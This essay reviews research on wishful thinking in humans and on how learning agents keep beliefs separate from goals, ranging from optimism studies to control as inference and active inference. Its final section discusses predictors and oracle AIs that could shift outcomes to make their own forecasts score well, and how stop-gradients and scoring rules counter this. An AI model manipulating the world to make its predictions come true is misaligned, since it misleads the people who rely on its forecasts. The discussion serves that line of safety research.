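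Many mental acts fall between the two. Suppose you glimpse a large yellowish blob at the edge of your vision. Turning your head to look is a behaviour that reward can discourage, because seeing a lion would be unpleasant. It is also how you find out whether there is a lion. Alexander thinks most people would turn their heads, but notes that they often fail at similar tasks, such as opening a budgeting program when they suspect they are behind on their taxes.

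Alexander suggests that taxes are so new in evolutionary terms that the brain handles them partly with machinery that reward can train. If reward could train all the machinery involved, people could learn to believe that they had paid, and they would go on believing it whatever the tax office wrote to them. Even if reward could train only 5% of it, they could still learn not to check. Political arguments might work the same way, with reward influencing which sources people consult, how much weight they give to an awkward fact and how readily they make excuses. Alexander also considers that evolution may have favoured putting some of these judgements under the control of reward because this kept people happy and good at politics.

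Alexander calls the idea speculative, and the tax example supports only part of it. A person who dreads opening the program already suspects the truth, so reward has trained a habit of not looking. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* (2023) likewise found that people preferred sources biased towards good news, apparently because the sources were pleasant rather than because they seemed more credible. Alexander's larger claim is that reward also affects how much people change their minds once they have seen the evidence.

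In an influential 1990 account of motivated reasoning, Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be rational, and will adopt it only if they can assemble a case that might persuade a neutral observer. Their wishes influence which memories and rules of inference they use to build the case. On this view, wishful thinking should occur only where the evidence is ambiguous. Ned's condition has no such limit, because his training could make him miss a spider in plain sight.

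### Good news and bad news

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) provide the best-known evidence that people give more weight to welcome information than to unwelcome information. They asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they showed the participant the average probability for someone in similar circumstances. In a second session, the participants estimated all the risks again.

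Someone who had put their risk of cancer at 40% and then saw an average of 30% might lower their estimate to 31%, while someone who had started at 10% might raise theirs only to 14%. Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. For every 10 points between the first estimate and the average, participants moved about 7 points if the news was good and about 3 if it was bad. They remembered both kinds of figures equally well, so forgetting the bad news does not explain the difference. In brain scans, activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked the size of the error when the news was bad, but less closely in the more optimistic participants.

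Shah, Harris and colleagues replied in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the pattern is a statistical artefact. An average is only indirect evidence about one person's risk. Suppose you think that 40% of people like you will be robbed, but that your own risk is 10% because you live somewhere safe. You then learn that the average is 30%. This is good news, so by Bayes' rule you should lower your own estimate to about 7%. The original method compares the 30% with your 10%, classes it as bad news, and counts your lower estimate as a change in the wrong direction.

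The problem remains even when the news is sorted correctly. Suppose three people work out their own risk by multiplying the average odds by a fixed factor. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. All three expect the average risk to be either 40% or 20%, then learn that it is 30%.

| Own odds compared with the average | Rational change after good news (expected 40%) | Rational change after bad news (expected 20%) |
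|---|---|---|
| Half | 25.0% to 17.6%, down 7.4 points | 11.1% to 17.6%, up 6.5 points |
| Equal | 40% to 30%, down 10 points | 20% to 30%, up 10 points |
| Double | 57.1% to 46.2%, down 11.0 points | 33.3% to 46.2%, up 12.8 points |

The person in the first row looks optimistic and the one in the last row looks pessimistic, though all three reason perfectly. Shah and colleagues found the apparent bias in simulated rational agents, and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

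Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, objected that the simulation's result depended on its assumptions. Almost all of its agents thought their risk was below average, like the person in the first row, and their odds averaged 0.70 times the norm. The figure was 1.12 among 32 real participants, close to the middle row, where a rational person shows no bias. Those participants also departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good. Similarly, Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, found that 27 people changed their estimates more after good news, even though rational updating would have produced the opposite.

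The two sides also disagreed about happy events. If the method creates the bias, people should seem pessimistic when they estimate their chances of something good. Shah's group found this pattern. Participants learned less from hearing that they were more likely than they had thought to live past 90 (Medical Xpress, 2016). Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, point to a flaw in these experiments. For happy events, bad news differed from the participants' first estimates by 13.6 points on average, and good news by 7.3. People tend to revise an estimate more when the news differs more from it, so this alone could make them look pessimistic.

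Garrett and Sharot ran a new study of 142 people, using everyday events whose average probabilities were spread evenly around 50%. For unpleasant events, participants moved their estimates 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8, a much smaller gap but still statistically significant. Marks and Baines also found optimistic updating after balancing the errors. However, Garrett and Sharot's simulations showed that a list of mostly rare events produces false optimism about misfortunes and false pessimism about pleasant events. This supports part of the original objection, because real misfortunes are mostly rare, so any study that uses them has to correct for this.

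The debate has since moved to events people have little stake in, such as buying laundry detergent. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, found apparently biased updating about these neutral events in three studies with 300 participants, which wishful thinking cannot explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, found no such bias in 100 new participants and argued that the earlier data didn't contain one either. But their table does little to establish that the bias is absent from the earlier data. Across all 500 of Burton's participants, including those in a fourth experiment, one method of analysis shows a strong effect and the other three give p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

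Punit Shah, who had led the 2016 critique, was part of the team that ran an independent replication, *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022). Healthy people updated their beliefs about misfortunes more after good news than after bad news, while people with depression updated about equally after both. A flaw in the method would not produce that difference unless it affected the two groups differently. The results for happy events were inconclusive.

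Outside this task, the asymmetry is small or missing. In a 2025 study of beliefs about climate change, the average effect was small: 47% of 604 participants gave more weight to good news and 33% gave more weight to bad news. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2021) found no asymmetry in financial decisions. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2025) found that people gave more weight to negative signals, and to the same extent when the signals were neither good nor bad news for them. If reward trained human judgement in general, people should favour good news wherever they have something to gain, so the evidence fits a weaker and more local influence.

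### A laboratory version of Ned

Engelmann and colleagues avoided much of this dispute by choosing which facts would be unwelcome. In five experiments with 1,714 people, they briefly showed each participant one of two types of pattern and paid them for identifying it correctly. In the first experiment, one type carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. In the others, the threat was losing money. The researchers kept changing which type was dangerous, so a general tendency to see one type more easily could not explain the results.

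Participants identified a pattern less accurately when it was the dangerous one. Their answers could not prevent the shock, so recognising the pattern brought them only anxiety and a small payment for being right. In the terms of the worked example, Ned cannot affect whether the spider bites, so recognising it frightens him without protecting him. The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, as Kunda's account would predict. It disappeared when the researchers presented the money as a gain instead of a loss, which may explain why earlier experiments, most of them about winning prizes, had mixed results.

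The researchers raised the bonus for accuracy by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments, wishful thinking did not fall, although participants took longer and said they were concentrating harder. In the fourth, participants could study the pattern for as long as they liked. Larger bonuses then reduced wishful thinking, mainly among those who used the extra time to get a clearer view of the pattern.

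These experiments are the closest human parallel to Ned, but they don't show that he and the participants have the same defect. Participants received no explicit feedback on their answers, and the researchers had not trained the bias into them over many trials. Anxiety may have affected their judgement as they looked, without changing their visual system.

### Bayes or Pascal?

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a mathematical model of how motives might change a belief at the moment of forming it. The model has two unconscious stages. In the first, a person uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. In the second, the person selects the hypothesis with the greatest expected value, given what it would be worth to accept it if it were true and if it were false. The selected hypothesis becomes the conscious belief:

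V(accept A) = Σ P(H | O) × V(A, H)

This is the expected utility formula, where the act is accepting a hypothesis. P(H | O) is the probability of hypothesis H after an observation O, and V(A, H) is the value of accepting A if H is true. In Rigoli's example, a person gives climate change a probability of 0.2 after seeing the evidence. Accepting that it is real is worth 10 to this person if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so the expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting that it is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person will believe in climate change despite judging it improbable. In the model, the person's confidence is the difference between the two expected values, 1.6.

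Blaise Pascal argued in his wager that a rational person should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, however uncertain God's existence is. Rigoli suggests that people already form many of their beliefs this way without knowing it. He sets an upper limit on the value a payoff can have, which avoids the conclusion that a large enough bribe could make anyone believe anything.

In the model, what people believe depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The model does not predict ordinary optimism, because a pleasant hypothesis, if true, brings the same benefit whether or not anyone believes it. That benefit adds equally to the value of believing and of not believing, so it cancels out. A rival model, in which people give a higher starting probability to whatever they hope for, would predict optimism across the board. Rigoli thinks the evidence for that is mixed,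 and finds more consistent evidence that the consequences of mistakes affect belief.

His main example is a 2009 experiment by Harris and colleagues about a child who picks apples in an orchard where some of the fruit is deadly. Participants estimated the chance that the child would pick a poisonous apple, and they gave higher estimates if the child's father could respond to their judgement by putting up a fence than if he could do nothing. Underestimating the risk matters only when someone can act on the estimate, much as Ned gains from seeing spiders in shadows only when escape is possible and bites are common. But participants might also have reported higher numbers than they believed so that the father would build the fence.

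Because the model allows any values, it can explain almost any belief. Rigoli imagines a woman named Sally whose friends mock people who worry about the climate. She rejects climate change because she would lose their admiration if she accepted it. If she were frightened of the consequences instead, she would accept it on the same evidence. Testing the model requires measuring her values separately from her beliefs. Engelmann's experiments come close because they set the payments for accuracy directly. Rigoli represents a strong motive to be accurate as a higher value for correct beliefs, which should reduce bias, but in three experiments much larger bonuses did not reduce it.

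If Rigoli is right, motivated reasoning does less damage than Ned's training. Ned's visual system no longer registers the spider, so the rest of his brain can't use that information. Rigoli's first stage still produces an unbiased probability, and bias enters only when the person settles on what to believe. Rigoli suggests that an oil executive may unconsciously recognise that climate change is plausible while sincerely denying it, which could help them persuade others. The executive's epistemic layer is intact, but the belief they consciously hold and act on comes from the later stage.

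## Can one process of inference serve both belief and action?

Rigoli's model still separates inference from motives, but some researchers have tried to do without this division. In their theories, an agent chooses actions with the same probabilistic inference it uses to form beliefs. Such an agent might need only one kind of learning, instead of the two that Demski disliked having to give an agent in *The Credit Assignment Problem*.

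### Inferring actions from success

Control as inference is the main version of this idea in reinforcement learning. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. A model of how situations follow from actions contains nothing about which situations are good, so Levine adds an imaginary event to each step. He calls the event optimality, and its probability rises with the reward:

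p(optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is the action and r is the reward, which must be zero or negative so that the result is a valid probability. A reward of 0 gives a probability of 1, a reward of −2.3 gives 0.1, and a reward of −4.6 gives 0.01. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal (a "success") and works out which actions it probably took, much as a doctor reasons from a symptom to its likely cause, with success as the symptom and the action as the cause.

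The method works well in a world without chance. Each sequence of actions has only one result, so the sequence with the highest total reward is also the most probable given success. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) confirms that finding the most probable sequence amounts to planning in such a world, but not in a world with chance, because a fixed sequence can't react to what happens along the way.

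Chance also affects the agent's beliefs. Success is evidence about everything that contributed to it, including luck. By Bayes' rule, the probability that situation s′ follows the action becomes:

p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) × p(success | s′) ÷ p(success | s, a)

The agent ordinarily predicts the next situation s′ with p(s′ | s, a). Assuming success raises this probability if s′ offers a better chance of success than the action does on average, and lowers it if s′ offers a worse one. An agent that assumes success therefore overestimates its chance of reaching a favorable situation, unless only one situation can follow the action.

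### A gamble and a safe option

Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble and a safe option. The gamble gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.1 and −4.6 otherwise. The safe option always gives −2.3. The gamble's expected reward is 0.9 × −4.6, or about −4.1, so the agent should choose the safe option.

Levine's formula turns the three rewards into probabilities of success: 1 for a win, 0.01 for a loss and 0.1 for the safe option. The gamble's overall chance of success is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, slightly better than the safe option's 0.1. An agent with no prior leaning towards either will therefore gamble with probability 0.109 ÷ 0.209, or 52%. If the agent assumes that the gamble succeeded, it will also put the chance that it won at 0.1 ÷ 0.109 = 0.92, although the true chance of winning is 0.1.

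Levine attributes this optimism to a mistake about what the agent controls. The inference treats the agent as able to influence chance as well as its own actions, with a penalty that grows as the odds move away from the true ones. With a 0.92 chance of winning, the gamble's expected reward would be −0.38. Subtracting the penalty of 1.84 for changing the odds that much gives −2.22, just better than −2.30 for the safe option.

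The figure of 0.92 is the correct probability that a past gamble was won, given that its result was a success. It becomes wishful thinking when the agent uses it as a forecast, because nobody has observed a success yet and the agent is treating its goal as evidence.

### Holding the odds fixed

Levine fixes this by letting the assumption of success change the agent's policy but not its beliefs about how the world responds. The agent looks for the policy closest to the success-conditioned behaviour while the odds stay at their true values. In the gambling example, each option is then weighted by the exponential of its expected reward, which is exp(−4.1), or about 0.016, for the gamble and 0.1 for the safe option. The agent therefore gambles about 14% of the time. It still gambles sometimes because this method also rewards variety in the agent's actions.

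Changing the rewards makes the difference between the two methods much clearer.

| | Chance of winning, given success | Gambles if it assumes success | Gambles if the odds stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.92 | 52% | 14% |
| All rewards doubled | 0.999 | 91% | 2% |
| Loss worsened to −100 | Almost 1 | 50% | Almost never |

Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is better, but it should bring the agent closer to always choosing that option, since larger rewards outweigh the bonus for variety. This happens when the odds are fixed, but an agent that assumes success gambles far more often. In the last row, a loss is more than 20 times as bad as before, and the agent that assumes success hardly reacts because it already assumed it would win.

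The repair separates belief from goal again. One process of inference still chooses the actions, but the designer prevents it from revising the world model based on what the agent wants. Levine calls the fix "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from ordinary probabilistic inference, which would update everything at once.

Later proposals separate beliefs from goals in other ways. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) treats the whole policy as the unknown and weights each policy by the exponential of its expected return. The calculation averages over luck before the agent's goal has any influence, so in the gamble it gives the same 14% for always gambling. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes an extra term, based on entropy (a measure of uncertainty), that turns the inference into a search for the highest expected reward. Both methods prevent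 the agent from counting on luck, but only by departing from plain conditioning on success.

### Learning from lucky runs

An agent can make the same mistake without an explicit world model. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from recordings of earlier behaviour to predict which action came next, given the situation and the total reward that eventually followed. To make it perform well, the user asks for a high reward, and it produces the actions that usually preceded one.

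*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails with a choice between three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The third is also a losing gamble. The recordings contain all three equally often. Among the runs that received exactly 1, two-thirds took the first action and one-third took the second. An agent that imitates those runs will take the second action a third of the time and average about −0.17, when it could have had 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because selecting the successful runs removes every run in which the second action lost.

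Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, an agent trained this way can reliably achieve a goal if and only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment behaved in that run. In the notation above, p(s′ | s, a, success) must equal p(s′ | s, a). Levine's repair imposes this condition explicitly.

Their method, ESPER, approximately meets the condition by changing the target given to the agent. One neural network assigns each recorded run to a group. A second network uses the group label to predict what the environment will do next, and training adjusts the labels until they no longer improve that prediction. The labels must still help predict the agent's actions, so the groups reflect similar behavior rather than similar luck. ESPER then replaces each run's reward with its group's average, and the agent learns to act on those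 averages.

| Best average score (maximum 1) | Decision Transformer | CQL, which learns a value function | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These results date from 2022, but the limitation still holds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists nearly deterministic environments among the conditions under which such agents provably find the best policy. Language models often meet that condition. Developers commonly have a model write many answers, then train it to imitate the good ones. Each new word is just added to the text so far, so luck has little effect on which answers are good.

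### When imitating success is safe

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) is more favourable to imitating success. Russo proves that if each run either succeeds or fails, imitating the successful runs never lowers the chance of success, even when outcomes depend partly on luck. An agent that imitates lucky runs copies their actions but "cannot re-create the luck". Even so, actions that more often led to success become more common.

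The gamble is consistent with this, because it did have the better chance of success, 0.109 against 0.1 for the safe option. The problem was how success was defined. Levine's exponential formula makes a big win count for far more than an average result, so the option most likely to succeed is not the one with the highest expected reward. Russo avoids this by scaling rewards from 0 to 1 and using them directly as probabilities of success, so a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and the safe option as 0.5. An agent that starts out choosing each option half the time and then imitates its successes will gamble 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%, of the time.

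On this scale, the agent's policy improves even though its estimate of luck gets worse. Every successful gamble is now a win, so the agent estimates the chance of winning given success as 1, when it should be 0.1. The error does no harm as long as the agent uses success only to adjust its actions. If it also used that estimate to decide how much of its winnings to spend in advance, it would go broke.

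Many systems define success as a reward above some threshold, which brings the danger back. Russo imagines 100 slot machines. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the rest average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. Up to a point, raising the threshold helps the agent pick out the reliable machine. Above that point, the volatile machines pass the threshold more often than the reliable one, and the agent learns to prefer them.

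Safe imitation can be very slow. In another of Russo's examples, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. An agent that tries both equally and then imitates its successes chooses the better one 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of problems, repeating this process eventually leads to the best policy. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by 0.505 ÷ 0.495, so the agent needs about 110 rounds to choose it 90% of the time. The agent also never discovers an action it didn't sometimes take at the start.

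Russo also shows that if the agent collects new runs after every small adjustment, imitating successful runs becomes REINFORCE, the algorithm Shah used as a counterexample to Demski. Inference can therefore improve actions without a protected epistemic layer, but it produces only a policy and doesn't also give the agent accurate beliefs about the world.

### Goals as expectations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated mainly with Karl Friston, describes goals as expectations. It extends predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. The brain can remove an error by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. According to active inference, a person on a cold day has a strong prior expectation of being warm, and puts on a coat to remove the mismatch.

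The person could also remove the mismatch by learning to expect the cold. If the brain only minimized surprise, its best strategy might be to sit in a dark, silent room where everything is predictable. Defenders of the theory usually reply that contrary evidence can't change some expectations, such as being warm, being fed and meeting new things. These expectations then behave like desires, or like the list in Anscombe's example, which the shopper keeps the same while he changes what is in the basket.

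Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare the theory with Levine's. Control as inference leaves the world model unbiased and adds success as a separate event. Active inference adds no event, but gives the world model a bias towards the observations that the agent prefers. The agent scores a plan by how well the expected observations match its preferences, plus how much it expects to learn:

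score(plan) = E[log p̃(o)] + expected information gain

E averages over the observations o that the agent expects if it follows the plan, and p̃(o) is the biased probability that represents the agent's preferences.

Suppose the preferences in the gamble follow the rewards, so that log p̃(o) equals the reward plus a constant. The first term then favours the safe option by 1.84, as before. But the gamble's outcome is uncertain, and learning it adds about 0.33 to the gamble's score. This reduces the safe option's advantage to 1.52, so the agent gambles about 18% of the time instead of 14%. It gives up some expected reward for the information even if it has no use for it. When knowledge is useful later, this bonus directs exploration towards things worth finding out, whereas control as inference, according to Millidge and colleagues, explores only at random.

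Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as "contaminating" an accurate model with values, and say that the theory of control as inference keeps perception and action separate. They don't consider the contamination a decisive objection to active inference. Some philosophers and neuroscientists see perception and action as one continuous loop in which biased perception may be essential to acting well. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) narrows the gap between the two theories by deriving an equivalent of active inference from inference-based control.

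However, to score a plan, the agent has to keep its preferences separate from its forecast, because the score compares what it prefers with what the plan will probably lead to. If it used its preferences as its forecast, every plan would seem to produce the same preferred observations, and it would have no basis for choosing between them. The formula therefore contains two sets of probabilities for the same observations, a forecast that should be accurate and preferences that the agent acts to fulfil. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the preferences as a separate factor, alongside the factors for how the world changes and what the agent observes.

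Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, respond to the worry that the theory has no term for desires. They hold that it is nevertheless compatible with explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. This is a reasonable defence if preferred observations do the work of desires under another name. But it gives up the more radical claim, which some of the theory's supporters make, that desires are nothing more than beliefs about the future. (Whether an agent's choices determine a unique division between the two is a separate question.)

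A reader of Demski's essay suggested that active inference might close the gradient gap. Demski agreed that it at least attempts to do so with one theory instead of two systems. But he suspected that it depends on a distinction between learning and inference, which would reintroduce the second layer. Planning may be just another inference, but it works well only if the agent has already learned an accurate model, and that learning could be the protected layer. He also pointed out that the theory makes everything epistemic, while his essay was mostly about what happens when everything is instrumental. He tentatively concluded that active inference obscures his problem more than it solves it.

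The examples in this section mostly support Demski's suspicion. Levine's repair assumes that the agent already has the right odds to hold fixed, and active inference needs an accurate forecast for each plan. Neither shows how an agent could learn these things from a signal that also contains its preferences. Active inference is more convincing as a compact description, with the value of information built in, of an agent that has already learned how its world works.

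### Agents that predict themselves

In most of these theories, the agent predicts the world and then decides what to do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of AIXI to agents that also predict their own actions. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. Its choices can therefore be evidence about the rest of the universe, especially about agents that resemble it.

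Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does. But an agent that is 90% sure its copy will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Evidential decision theory recommends this because it treats the agent's choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither copy's choice affects the other's.

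An evidential agent conditions on its own action, not on the result it hopes for, so it doesn't assume good luck. Learning that it had chosen the gamble would leave its chance of winning at 0.1. Meulemans and colleagues remove the boundary between the agent and its world, but their agents still keep beliefs separate from goals. Bayes' rule updates the agents' predictions, including those about themselves, and a planner or a learned policy then uses those predictions to seek reward.

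Another recent idea comes closer to merging the two. It defines an agent's goals as events the agent expects only because it will act to bring them about. Someone training for a marathon expects to run it, and would stop expecting to if they stopped training. The definition fits many plans, but it also counts unwanted outcomes as goals. A smoker trying to quit may expect to be smoking next year, and will be right only because of their own actions.

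The definition also leaves open how an agent comes to have one goal rather than another. For example, a person might go for a run if they think it more likely than not that they will, and stay at home otherwise. Whether they are certain that they will run or certain that they won't, their forecast will be perfectly accurate. A system that learns only from its errors therefore has no basis for choosing between the two forecasts. In this case, a wish to be fit could determine which forecast the person believes without making it any less accurate.

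## Why does a predictor not change the world to make its predictions true?

The undecided runner's forecast comes true because the runner acts on it. A forecast can also come true because other people act on it, as when a newspaper starts a bank run by predicting one. An epistemic layer could therefore reduce its errors either by improving its forecasts or by making the world easier to forecast. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski asks why learning systems so often improve the forecast without changing the world to fit it.

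Demski finds it puzzling that a learner whose belief doesn't fit the facts changes the belief rather than the facts. Accuracy is a match between the two, so a process that maximised the match should change whichever is easier to change. He calls the learner's behaviour partial agency, meaning that it optimises through some channels of influence while ignoring others. Another example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known for never swerving would win more often. But in a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, each player picks the best strategy without considering how the other player would react to knowing it.

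It isn't obvious how partial agency could last. A learner that also used the neglected channel would score better, so a process that selects for high scores should eventually favour that learner.

### One answer at a time

Demski's tentative explanation is that training usually produces myopia, in which a learner optimises each answer without regard to its effect on later ones. In supervised learning, the training procedure adjusts a network to bring each of its answers closer to a known correct answer. If one part of the network could make the second question much easier by making the first answer slightly worse, this might add 0.2 to the first error and subtract 1 from the second, reducing the network's total error by 0.8.

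But the adjustment after the second question strengthens whichever parts gave the easy answer, regardless of which part made it easy. If ten parts can give that answer equally well, and the manipulative part is one of them, it gets a tenth of the credit, or 0.1. This is less than its loss of 0.2, so training weakens it. The other nine are like the parasites in Holland's economy of rules, except that here they help by keeping training from reinforcing manipulation. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it credits actions with rewards that arrive later.

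Rohin Shah suggested a simpler explanation. Learning algorithms usually treat each piece of data as independent of the others, so they can't account for one answer influencing the next question. Demski replied that the same result holds for Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis and doesn't assume independence. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis starts out nine times as probable as an honest one. To steer events, it has to give a probability of 0.5 to an outcome that the honest hypothesis gives 0.8, and the outcome then occurs. This makes the next question easier, but both hypotheses benefit equally. Each round therefore multiplies the honest hypothesis's relative odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and after five rounds it is the more probable one. Eventually the manipulative hypothesis has too little weight to steer the system's forecasts.

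Demski presents this argument as "very rough intuitions" and asks whether anyone can make it precise. The argument also covers only how one answer affects later questions. It does not cover a forecast that influences the event it predicts, because no parasite shares the benefit in that case.

### A forecast that improves its own score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by announcing something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if anything else has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly proper. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster announces p, the expected squared error is:

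q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster controls only the first term and does best by announcing q.

Now suppose people react to the forecast, so that announcing p makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls this kind of influence drift, because the probability moves part of the way from a base value towards the forecast, in this case halfway from 0.6.

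| Announced probability | True probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Only a forecast of 0.6 is still correct after it is announced. But the expected error is 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as p rises, so a forecaster gets the best score by announcing 1. That forecast is wrong, because the event then happens only 80% of the time, but announcing it makes the event predictable enough to outweigh the inaccuracy.

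Exaggerating a forecast doesn't always help the predictor. In the same paper's other model, reversion, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win don't bother to vote. If announcing a probability of 1 cut the candidate's chances to 0.5, the expected error would be 0.5.

### Holding the outcome fixed

In the drift example, the forecast affects the error both directly and through the true probability. The total rate at which the error changes as p rises is:

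2(p − q) + 0.5(1 − 2p) = −0.1

The first part is the effect of changing the forecast while the truth stays the same, and the second is the effect of changing the truth. They always sum to −0.1, so a learner that follows both will keep raising its forecast until it reaches 1. A stop-gradient blocks the learning signal from the second part. This leaves 2(p − q), which equals p − 0.6, so training lowers any forecast above 0.6 and raises any forecast below it. Levine's repair for control as inference similarly holds the odds fixed while the policy changes.

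Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that standard training can have this effect even if nobody adds it deliberately. Each step compares a forecast with an outcome that has already happened, and the gradient treats that outcome as fixed. If developers instead used the same score as a reward for an algorithm such as REINFORCE, training would reinforce a forecast of 1 over a forecast of 0.6, because it would score higher on average. The protection therefore comes from how the system learns rather than from the goal of accuracy.

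### Can a better scoring rule help?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a different scoring rule could make honest forecasts score best. They had in mind an oracle AI, which makes forecasts but has no goals of its own, like the later proposal for a Scientist AI. They proved that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives the best score to a forecast that is not self-consistent, even where exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

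The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. With squared error and two possible outcomes, the gap between the announced and true probabilities is at most half the slope of the influence. The slope in the example is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.10.

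For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as anyone likes, but these rules make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. By their formula, a rule that keeps the error below 0.01 in the example would penalize a small mistake near a probability of two-thirds about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near one-half. A system trained this way might forecast badly around one-half. They prove that every rule this accurate has a similar imbalance, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes.

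*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another option, competition between forecasters, for decisions in which experts predict the outcome of each available action before the decision maker picks one. The principle also works in the drift example. Suppose the public sees the average of two forecasts, and each forecaster earns the other's squared error minus their own. The part of the error that comes from the event's unpredictability is the same for both, so it cancels out. If both start at 0.6 and one moves to 1, the average is 0.8 and the true probability becomes 0.7. The forecaster who exaggerated is now off by 0.3 and the other by 0.1, so exaggerating loses 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08.

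### Honest forecasts with bad results

When a forecast affects the outcome, an honest forecaster can have several accurate forecasts to choose from. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a bank run depends on a newspaper's forecast, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct once published. A newspaper that keeps changing its forecast to the probability its last one produced will end up at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. If it starts at 0.65, it will therefore help raise the probability of a run to 0.9 while forecasting honestly.

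A stop-gradient doesn't prevent this, but Treutlein and Hudson still prefer it to a system that optimises its choice among self-consistent forecasts, because that choice might serve a harmful goal. They think the safest predictor would forecast only things it can't influence.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate among economists over forecasts that affect their own outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. On a graph of the true probability against the announced one, a continuous line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

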